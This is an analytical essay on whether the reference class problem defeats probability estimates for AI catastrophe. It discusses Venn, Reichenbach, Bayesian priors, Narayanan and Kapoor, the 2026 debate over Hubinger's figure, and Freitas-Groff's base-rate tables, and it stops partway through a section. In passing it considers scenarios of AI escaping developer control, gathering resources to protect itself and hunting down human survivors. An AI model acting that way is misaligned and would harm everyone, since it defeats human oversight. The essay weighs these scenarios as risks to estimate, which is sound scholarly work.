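# The reference class problem as grounds for denying AI catastrophe probabilities

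## Reference classes, base rates and why superhuman AI is a hard case

Some critics of AI forecasting use the reference class problem, an old difficulty in probability theory, to argue that nobody can justify a probability for an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control because of AI. People usually estimate a risk by collecting past cases of the same kind (a reference class) and working out how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate). The critics argue that nothing in the past resembles superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, so no base rate applies to it. Without a base rate, they conclude, nobody has grounds for a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write that extinction from AI has no reference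 class because it is "an event like no other".

They also grant that this is a matter of degree, since no forecast has a clearly correct reference class. An insurer pricing a driver's risk might count accidents among drivers in the same city, of the same age, or with the same kind of car. Insurers routinely make such choices and still stay in business. To judge the argument about AI, we need to know why the choice does so little harm in insurance and when it starts to matter.

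### John Smith's several death rates

In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an invented man called John Smith. If Smith is fifty, and eight in ten men of fifty live another eleven years, that suggests he has an eight in ten chance of reaching sixty-one. But Smith may also be English and have tuberculosis, and each description puts him in a class with its own death rate. Nothing about Smith determines which class to use. In a variant with made-up figures, Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Of men of thirty, 98 in 100 survive another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, and all three statistics can be true together.

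When one reference class sits inside another, a fairly good solution is to use the narrower one, up to a point. Men of fifty are a subset of men, who are a subset of mammals, and hardly anyone would forecast Smith's death from the mortality of mammals. But if the class is narrowed further by his trade, district and diet, Smith eventually becomes its only member, and there are no statistics to use. Venn advised widening the class until the extra cases no longer make up for the loss of similarity.

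The standard form of the advice, which the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave in 1949, is to use the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. Thorn explains in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that if an object belongs to class R, and a share r of the members of R have some feature, that is a reason to give the object a probability r of having it. If two such reasons conflict, the one from the more specific class takes precedence.

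Venn had already described a case where this rule fails. Suppose a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten consumptives, and Smith is a consumptive Englishman. Neither class is narrower than the other, because some Englishmen are healthy and some consumptives are foreign. The two figures don't limit Smith's chances much either, since both could hold whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen recovered in Madeira or nearly all died there. Reichenbach accepted that no inference is possible without figures for consumptive Englishmen, and that the only remedy is to collect them.

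Venn thought that in practice most people would go by Smith's lungs, because lungs have more to do with health than birthplace does. That is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about causes that neither table contains.

Thorn disputes Reichenbach's verdict and offers a way to get a number from the two tables alone. Robert lives in a south-facing flat, where 60% of residents own cars, and on the third floor, where 40% do. Nobody has figures for south-facing flats on the third floor. Take every pair made of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keep only the pairs who match, both owning cars or neither. Robert paired with himself is such a pair. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of car owners among the matching pairs is

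$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}$$

which for Robert comes to one half. Since this set of pairs is, on Thorn's definition, more specific than either original class, Reichenbach's own preference for the specific favours it. Smith's chances in Madeira also come out at one half, if everyone there is either helped or harmed.

One half looks reasonable when the evidence is equally strong in both directions, but the formula is harder to accept when both rates are low. If two overlapping classes each have a failure rate of one in twenty, the formula gives a probability of about one in 360. That would be right if the prior odds of failure were even and each class supplied separate evidence against it. If both rates are low for the same reason, the formula counts that reason twice.

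Most of this matters little to an insurer. Venn noticed that an office could charge Smith either the rate for Englishmen or the rate for consumptives and still be right over many customers, so long as the mix of customers stayed the same. Roth and Tolbert (2025) defend a modern version of this point in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*. They argue that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem, but that those tools cannot settle the probability of an individual case. An AI catastrophe is an extreme example of an individual case, so if they are right, the tools cannot settle its probability.

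### Frequency and credence

Single cases are difficult partly because "probability" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts: how strongly some evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical feature of the world, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay.

Frequentists use the physical concept of probability, defining it as the share of cases in a class, or in a long series, that have the outcome. On this reading, a man has one probability of living to eighty as a male, another as a non-smoker and a third as a male non-smoker, but no single probability of his own. The mathematician Richard von Mises concluded that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning at all for a single person. By that standard, the probability of an AI catastrophe is meaningless too. But so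 is any patient's prognosis, which is a serious objection to using the standard against AI forecasts.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a person can have one about an event that happens only once. Someone who thinks that odds of three to one against a candidate are fair has a credence of one quarter that the candidate will win, whether or not there has been a similar election before. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are credences, so the lack of a frequency does not by itself show that there is no probability.

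The step may still be there to take, though, because a credence needs some basis, and frequencies in similar cases are the most familiar one. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, presses this point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors read probabilities as credences about the individual patient, partly to avoid problems of this sort. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should guide the judgement, and that a change of interpretation doesn't touch it. (The philosopher Alan Hájek goes further and argues that every informative theory of probability has its own version of the problem.)

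### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters have a practical reason to look for a reference class even when the choice is unclear, and it is usually explained with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls a team in Israel in the 1970s that had spent about a year writing a textbook for a school course in judgement and decision making. Each member wrote down how long the draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about similar teams. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Minutes earlier, Fox had guessed about two years too, but the book took another eight.

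The team's guesses came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written, the chapters left and the pace so far. Fox's recollection supplied the outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases. The outside view accounts for divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials, which no planner would list in advance, because such things had also delayed the earlier teams. Kahneman treats the resulting figure as an anchor and adjusts it for what is special about the case. He calls the accuracy of this forecast a fluke, and makes his general argument conditional on the phrase "if the reference class is properly chosen".

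The proviso matters a lot. Lovallo and Kahneman later wrote out the method as a series of steps, reproduced in *The outside view*, a teaching chapter on business decisions. The first step is to choose a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable. Their example is a manager planning a plant to make olefins, a family of industrial chemicals, by a new process. The obvious class is existing olefin plants, but they suggest that other chemical plants built around new processes may predict better, because the newness of the process may matter more than the product. This is the same problem as Smith in Madeira, and they settle it as Venn did, by a judgement about causes, so choosing a class for the outside view involves a little of the inside view.

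Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, report that decision makers tend to see their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. People say "this case is like no other" about textbooks and kitchen renovations, so the claim alone should not persuade anyone when it is made about AI. But the evidence for the outside view comes mostly from cases that closely resemble their predecessors. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, cites a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it, just as they usually had. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects there that such studies deal with near-repeats. One year's optimism about Christmas shopping, he argues, is far more like the previous year's than the invention of the internet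 is like the invention of agriculture. This objection seems right, so the outside view's record with essays and textbooks is only weak evidence of its reliability for AI.

### Estimating a rate when the count is zero

Even if someone settles on a reference class, the number of human extinctions recorded in it must be zero, since nobody would be around to record one. The simple estimate of a rate, k bad outcomes divided by n cases, is then zero however small n is. After three harmless inventions, for example, the same formula would put the probability of harm from a fourth at zero.

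The usual repair treats the true rate as unknown and begins with a prior, the probability held before the evidence in question is taken into account. A convenient family of priors is Beta(a, b), which gives each possible rate θ between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1). Observing k bad outcomes in n cases multiplies that weight by θ^k(1−θ)^(n−k). The result is again a Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is the estimate of the rate, and also the probability that the next case turns out badly:

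$$\frac{k+a}{n+a+b}$$

The prior works as if the forecaster had seen *a* bad outcomes and *b* harmless ones before starting to count. Since *a* is always above zero, so is the estimate. This makes sense apart from the algebra, because a short clean record is consistent with rates well above zero as well as with zero. If one case in five went badly, a run of twenty clean cases would still turn up about once in a hundred tries.

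Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of reference classes for superhuman AI, uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for past inventions. If none of n cases had a bad outcome, the estimated probability is 1/(2n + 2), so twenty such cases would give 1/42, or about 2.4%. For the same twenty cases, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, gives about 4.5%, while Beta(0.01, 0.99), which starts from an expected rate of one in a hundred, gives about 0.05%. When no bad outcomes have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges for extinction.

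The choice of prior matters much less once some cases in the reference class have had the outcome in question. If four of twenty have had it, the three priors give 21%, 23% and 19%. Because some inventions have transformed the world, Freitas-Groff trusts the estimates of how often that happens more than the estimates of how often inventions end the world.

The choice of class also affects the estimate through n, the number of cases counted. A forecaster can count twenty kinds of dangerous invention or two hundred separate inventions. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and no catastrophes on record, the first count gives an estimate of 1/42 and the second gives 1/402. Freitas-Groff counts both ways.

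### The classes people propose for AI

Five kinds of class come up most often.

- Past technologies are the most literal choice, since superhuman AI would be an invention and people could reasonably have feared some earlier inventions too.
- More capable species, above all humans, give a record of what happens to other animals when a cleverer one arrives.
- Economic revolutions, such as the industrial revolution, offer a guide to how far a new way of producing things can remake a society.
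- Known extinction threats, from asteroids to engineered diseases, form a class because AI is one more thing that people say could end humanity.
- Organisations, meaning governments and corporations, combine many minds into something arguably more capable than any one person, so their share of the world's resources hints at how much AI might come to control.

The five classes don't all measure the same outcome. A record of species can show extinctions, whereas a record of governments and corporations mostly shows who holds power, which is more relevant to loss of control. None of the five falls neatly within another, so the rule of choosing the narrowest class can't be used to rank them.

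Superhuman AI would arguably belong to all five classes, so the forecaster faces roughly the same problem as Smith's doctor did over Madeira. The doctor could look for other consumptive Englishmen, but no past case belongs to all of these classes, so nobody can collect the statistics Reichenbach asked for until superhuman AI itself provides the first case.

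## The case for denial: no reference class, so no usable probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters without a good reference class have no other way to get a reliable probability. They consider three ways of persuading a sceptic to accept a probability. An inductive estimate comes from counting past cases, a deductive estimate from a theory of how the event would happen, and a subjective estimate from the forecaster's own judgement. They argue that nobody has suitable cases or a reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, and that judgement without either amounts to a guess.

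They also warn that a number proves nothing by itself. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the claim seriously without seeing their evidence. They think people question percentages about AI less because percentages usually come from some method.

### How closely past cases resemble the new one

Past cases are a good guide to a new one when similar processes produce both. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that similarity as a spectrum, with coin tosses at the reliable end. For car accidents, using a different set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate by a tolerable 20%. Geopolitical events are further from the reliable end. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but that a forecaster could have grouped it with failed negotiations, countries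 leaving international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much harder to match to a reference class than any of these. Forecasters are mainly unsure whether anyone will build superhuman AI and whether people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor say the proposed classes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, provide no information about either question.

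The spectrum is a reply to the objection that people make forecasts even though every event is unique in some way. We can roughly measure an event's place on it by how much the estimate changes when a reasonable person swaps one reference class for another. For AI, counting past inventions differently is enough to change the estimate nearly tenfold, even before anyone considers other classes, such as species or governments.

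But Narayanan and Kapoor's spectrum also makes their conclusion look too strong. If resemblance fades gradually, the evidence from distant cases should too, and they don't say where it reaches zero. They also accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight. Both points fit better with base rates being weak evidence about AI than with their being no evidence.

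### Calculating the risk from a theory

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Conan Doyle story in which Sherlock Holmes gives a stakeout a chance of exactly two-thirds of catching a suspect. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. He can calculate the odds because the only thing he can't predict is which bust holds the jewel.

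Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid catastrophe even though nobody has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extend the curve to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the result but think the method works only because the system is purely physical.

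The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has equations for either. The nearest thing to a calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is an estimate of the computing power that human-level AI would need. It takes an assumed figure for the number of computations a human brain does, and assumes that a machine must do about as many. Even if both assumptions were right, nobody could tell from the result whether people could control the machine.

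They add that a forecaster with a good model must still allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and that no model can supply that number. This is true, but it also applies to asteroids. If a guess about model error doesn't invalidate the asteroid estimate, a similar guess doesn't by itself disqualify an estimate for AI. The more serious problem is that forecasters have no trusted model for AI.

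### Trusting the forecaster instead

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't justify trusting a number the forecaster can't explain, because the reference class problem affects records too. Suppose someone who has called many elections correctly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. People shouldn't believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections gives no reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings. Similarly, trusting a forecaster on AI extinction because of their record assumes that the question is like those they have answered well before.

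Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament on existential risks, where estimates differed by orders of magnitude. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold, and killed everyone by accident. In another, the AI went to space for its resources and left people alone. The pair found no special knowledge in these reasons, only speculation that anyone might offer.

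Rare events raise a further difficulty, which they illustrate with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1%. F is clearly better, but the scores barely show it. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability p is below G's floor ε, G's score is worse than F's by (ε − p)² on average. Taken over all questions, the difference is

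$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon - p)^2 \, dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}$$

or about one part in three million when ε is 0.01. Luck swamps a difference that small. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

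That goes too far, because in their example F and G answer different questions, so each one's luck adds noise to the comparison. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about a thousand of those, the ones about events rarer than one in a hundred, separate the two forecasters, so a tester could ask just those. Such a test is laborious but possible. However, its questions would have to be about things like bank failures and earthquakes, and success with those might not carry over to AI, so the difficulty with rare events is again the reference class problem.

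In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that it is still unclear how far this success extends to unusual ones. Forecasters are generally successful, but AI progress looks like an exception. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. An OpenAI model then solved one.

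This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts that a forecasting record carries over to other kinds of questions, but it doesn't fit everything they say. They expected forecasts of AI milestones to be more dependable than forecasts of extinction. They also suspected forecasters of exaggerating, whereas these forecasters underestimated what AI could do. That error doesn't show that extinction forecasts are too low, because forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its danger.

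### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that AI has no reference class may be drawing any of three conclusions, and each needs further premises.

- There is no such thing as the probability of an AI catastrophe. This needs von Mises's view that single cases have no probability.
- People can have credences about an AI catastrophe, but no particular figure is justified. This needs the premise that only past cases or a theory can justify a figure, and that for AI both are too poor to justify even a rough one.
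- No figure is a legitimate basis for coercive policy. This needs a principle from political philosophy, that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It also needs the figures for AI to be beliefs of that kind.

In their notes, Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events, and they don't claim that there is no probability of AI catastrophe. They call their argument empirical and allow that better forecasts could become possible. They also endorse a forecast that gives AI a 96% chance of matching people on certain graduate exams before 2040.

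They argue that none of the extinction figures in the policy debate is justified, and they base their main conclusion, which is about policy, on that claim. They do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they think companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful.

Public decisions require a justification that private ones don't. Someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models asks people who benefit from those models to give something up, so it should be able to show them why. An experienced forecaster's estimate of 10% is a poor justification if the forecaster can't explain the number either.

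This argument could hold even if some credences are justified. A researcher might have good grounds for a figure of 5% after years of work with AI systems, yet be unable to explain them to the public. But the principle behind the argument is demanding. Governments set budgets using growth forecasts that reasonable economists reject, and few people think this makes the taxes illegitimate. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that explanation matters most when a policy is costly and the costs fall unevenly. They also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is why they set aside the ways forecasters might guess too low.

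A small probability can have large consequences for policy when multiplied by the number of lives at stake. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to call for drastic measures, but at 0.01% the expected loss is a hundred times smaller. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers is very unsure how large the risk is, but offers the calculation as a reason for mathematicians to work on safety. Nobody is coerced, so the conclusion about policy does not apply to this calculation. But if no figure is ever justified, Gowers has no more justification for using 0.1% than for using a thousandth of it.

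The argument about policy also does not apply to a case for regulation made without a probability estimate. An advocate can describe how an AI system might escape its developers' control, and propose rules to prevent it, without saying how likely that is.

### The dispute over Hubinger's ten per cent

These conclusions were easy to confuse in the autumn of 2026, when the argument about extinction figures reached a wide audience. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what people intend, posted that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The BBC covered Hubinger's statement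 on 9 September, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

One early objection was that nobody had clearly said which event the probability referred to. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes are supposed to be as bad as extinction, and finds "AI" too vague a name for a hazard. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had also argued that we can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to stop it, but that AI has no obvious equivalent to this question, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

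A question with no clear meaning has no probability, so one can deny that a probability exists by arguing that the question is unclear. But forecasters can often solve this problem by stating the question more clearly. Hubinger's outcome and deadline were already fairly definite, though the post didn't specify what people would do about the risk in the meantime.

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objected that Hubinger had no evidence. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Hubinger with epidemiologists during the Covid pandemic, who could compare earlier outbreaks and apply well-tested biology. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold grants that credences can help people compare beliefs and revise them as information arrives, but objects to publishing them as if they were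 expert findings.

Gold holds that the figure is unjustified, not meaningless, and advises warning people without using numbers. It is less clear how this complaint fits with the concession that people can usefully revise these credences when they learn something. If they can, then evidence has some bearing on the credences, even if it is too thin to support a figure like 10%. Gold also points out that Hubinger left college only in 2019, but someone with forty years' experience would not have observed an AI extinction either.

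Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes much the same case and calls a probability of AI extinction "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and centuries of data, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a hundred years of aviation records. AI extinction has no such baseline, so even a better method would have no data to work with. Shendruk adds that combining many baseless numbers produces one baseless number. The same objection would apply to a 2024 survey, cited by Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

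Most of Shendruk's article supports the claim that no figure is justified, although calling the prediction "meaningless" suggests something stronger. One passage conflicts with both claims. Shendruk writes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time, which treats failed prophecies as a reference class with a base rate of zero. If no past case can tell us anything about extinction from AI, failed prophecies can't either. If they do count, the dispute is about which reference class to use.

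The economist and columnist Tim Harford was more interested in the purpose of such forecasts. The title of Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*, uses the common slang for a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity. Harford quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Tetlock usually holds forecasters to account by defining the outcome, setting a deadline and waiting. This method is of little use when the outcome is everyone's death, because nobody would be left to check the forecast.

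Harford sees some promise in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. People can check the forecasts of the smallest disasters, which involve the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and might learn something about larger risks from the results. So far the systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

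Astronomers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs both. Small and large AI disasters are probably not related in that way. A fraud that uses AI to steal a billion pounds and an AI that escapes human control may have little in common besides the technology.

Harford suspects that swapping extinction figures, even excellent ones, is a poor way to begin a serious conversation about AI. This main objection rests on a comparison with planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who once forecast world demand for computing power without thinking about what form that power would take. However accurate their figure was, they couldn't have learned from it that customers would want laptops and game consoles. The objection is about usefulness, so it doesn't establish any of the three conclusions, but it gives policymakers another reason not to dwell on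 the number.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has come closer than these writers to saying that no probability exists. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, a probability given for a very unlikely event in a complex system mostly reflects the assessor's confidence. Someone who accepts credences can agree with that and still use the figure, since a credence is a measure of confidence.

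Pinker later objects mostly to the theory behind worries about AI. In a comment that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accuses people who worry about AI of piling one dubious assumption on another. A good reference class wouldn't answer that objection.

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates reward showmanship, and stood by the claim that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". Calling a scenario preposterous implies that it is very unlikely, so Pinker can't also think that likelihood has no meaning here.

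Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's first argument. Pinker thinks people who fear superhuman AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This argument takes an inside view of AI and doesn't depend on whether AI has a reference class.

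Alexander's reply relies on a trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and Alexander expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, so he concludes that the models will surpass people at some point. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 did this easily.

Pinker's next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), discusses Alexander's own estimate of the probability of extinction, which ranges from one in five to one in three. Pinker remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and links to a betting market. The comparison makes Alexander's figure look extravagant, but it makes sense only if one-off events can have probabilities that people can sensibly compare.

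*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes Pinker as dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points", which fits the claim that the odds are unjustified. It also describes both men as agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. If that is a fair summary, neither thinks regulation has to wait for an agreed probability.

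Alexander's reply affects one of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, although it isn't about reference classes. They said that we can learn nothing from the proposed classes about whether anyone will develop superhuman AI. But successive AI models are a class of past cases that is relevant to that question, and the class has grown since they wrote in 2024. It is much less informative about whether people would keep control of superhuman AI, because none of those models was superhuman in the relevant sense.

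## The case for using base rates anyway

Freitas-Groff agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that superhuman AI is unprecedented, but argues that it fits loosely into several reference classes and that even a loose fit gives forecasters a starting point. His 2023 survey gives figures for six of these classes.

One of his reasons is that we can test some claims about AI against history. A common claim is that almost any intelligent agent, whatever its goals, will try to gather resources and protect itself. If that holds for intelligence in general, it should hold for intelligent animals, so it makes sense to check how intelligent species have treated others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that classes like this one provide no information about whether people would lose control of AI, which seems too strong. If intelligent species had never harmed others, people would rightly treat that as evidence against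 the argument, so the actual record must provide some evidence too.

He also thinks base rates help because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Someone who finds an event unlikely may write down 1% when one in a million is closer to the truth. A record of similar events can at least suggest the right order of magnitude.

Five of the six classes yield a figure for extinction. The figures below are weighted averages for a period of fifty years.

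| Class | What the figure measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Share of other species that a newcomer drives extinct | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that a frightening invention ends humanity | 3.94% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that AI like today's kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance that a recognised threat ends humanity | 0.0054% |

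The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. We need to look at how he got each one to see whether the figures are useful despite this spread.

### Species that met a cleverer one

About half of all megafauna species, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans reached them. If superhuman AI is to people as people were to mammoths, the base rate is about 50%, or 67% if we count genera, which are groups of related species.

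Freitas-Groff then lowers the 50% estimate because humans may be an unusual member of the class. There are eight species of great ape, all fairly clever, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven anything extinct. He therefore divides the 50% by eight, which gives about 6%. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate gives about 0.1%. To support this step, he quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

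He also includes invasive mammals, since they arrive suddenly with abilities the local animals have never faced. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no such effect.

So the result depends mostly on which animals count as "more capable". A forecaster can reasonably object to the division because superhuman AI looks more like humans, the one ape species that took over the planet, than like an average ape. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans are probably also the most intelligent species, and that this could make AI more dangerous than the averages suggest.

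The fifty-year limit adds another assumption. Humans took tens of thousands of years to finish off the megafauna, so an AI working at the same speed would do almost nothing in fifty. But an AI might think far faster than people do. Freitas-Groff therefore also measures time by the number of computations an intelligent being has performed, and on that measure fifty years is long enough for all the damage. He gives weight to both assumptions. (The summary of his survey gives an average of 6.69%, but the detailed section on species gives 8.24% for what seems to be the same quantity.)

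The best reason to use this class is that it tests the arguments for AI risk. Most of those arguments are about intelligence, and only other species have had to live with a more intelligent newcomer. The main objection is that humans killed other animals by hunting them, spreading disease and taking their habitat, and AI might do none of these. Freitas-Groff replies that in each case a species used its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. This is a fair reply about motive, but it doesn't show that the death rate would be similar.

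A forecaster who uses the share of species that died out as humanity's chance of extinction is also treating humanity as a species drawn at random. Megafauna were large and bred slowly. People breed slowly too, but there are eight billion of them, living in almost every climate. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, would be a closer match, but researchers disagree about how many of these species *Homo sapiens* wiped out.

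Extinctions are also hard to count and to attribute to humans. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *How many species has humanity driven extinct* mentions 1,381 species that are probably extinct but still listed as critically endangered because nobody has searched hard enough. Another points out that some species would have died out without us. Correcting for this makes little difference, at least for mammals in the last ice age. About 34% of them disappeared over some 40,000 years, while the fossil record suggests that about 4% normally would have.

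The details of the extinction record may be more useful than the average. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside them for much longer. If the analogy holds at all, it suggests a sudden jump in AI ability would be much more dangerous than a gradual rise.

### Threats that scientists have already studied

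Freitas-Groff's lowest figure comes from a reference class of asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and other threats for which researchers have made partly empirical estimates. These estimates are not observed frequencies. For bioterrorism, researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of past attacks and extended it to eight billion deaths. This gives a chance of about 1 in 89,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years, the highest in the class.

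A good reason to include AI here is that ending humanity is hard whatever the cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point in detail. A disaster could kill billions of people and destroy modern civilisation without causing extinction, because people are spread across the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure.

The objection is that, unlike an asteroid, an AI with the goal of killing people, or with a goal that required their deaths, could seek out survivors until none were left. Freitas-Groff considers this the main reason the figure is probably too low. But he also sees an argument that it is too high, since scientists have studied threats like asteroids and confirmed that they could plausibly kill everyone, and nobody has done that for AI.

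Freitas-Groff's result depends heavily on which estimates he included. A more recent review, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, while other researchers call it extremely low. Freitas-Groff excluded estimates that express only personal confidence, so Ord's isn't in his reference class. A risk of 1 in 30 per century is about 1.7% over fifty years, or thirty times Freitas-Groff's highest entry. His rule is sensible if the aim is to base a guess on something firmer than another guess. But it leaves out the dangers that most resemble AI, because people can't yet estimate the risk from a new technology empirically.

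For natural threats alone, the low figures look sound. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year. That is less than 0.006% over fifty years, close to Freitas-Groff's average for the class. This estimate is disputed because it ignores ways modern civilisation might be more fragile than a band of hunters.

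### Inventions that could have looked deadly

To estimate how often a threatening invention ends humanity, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None did, so after n such inventions, his Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives a 1/(2n + 2) chance that the next one will.

He counted the cases in three ways. He first counted fairly distinct categories of threatening inventions, then counted the inventions one by one. For the third count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly link to extinction, and used this share to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed as alarming. He doesn't print the counts, but we can recover them from his results using the formula. For instance, if the chance is 5%, then 2n + 2 must be 20, so n is 9.

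| What counts as a case | Number of cases | Estimated chance of extinction | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category of threatening inventions | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| A single threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| A past technology as alarming as today's | about 6.9 | 6.33% | 49% |

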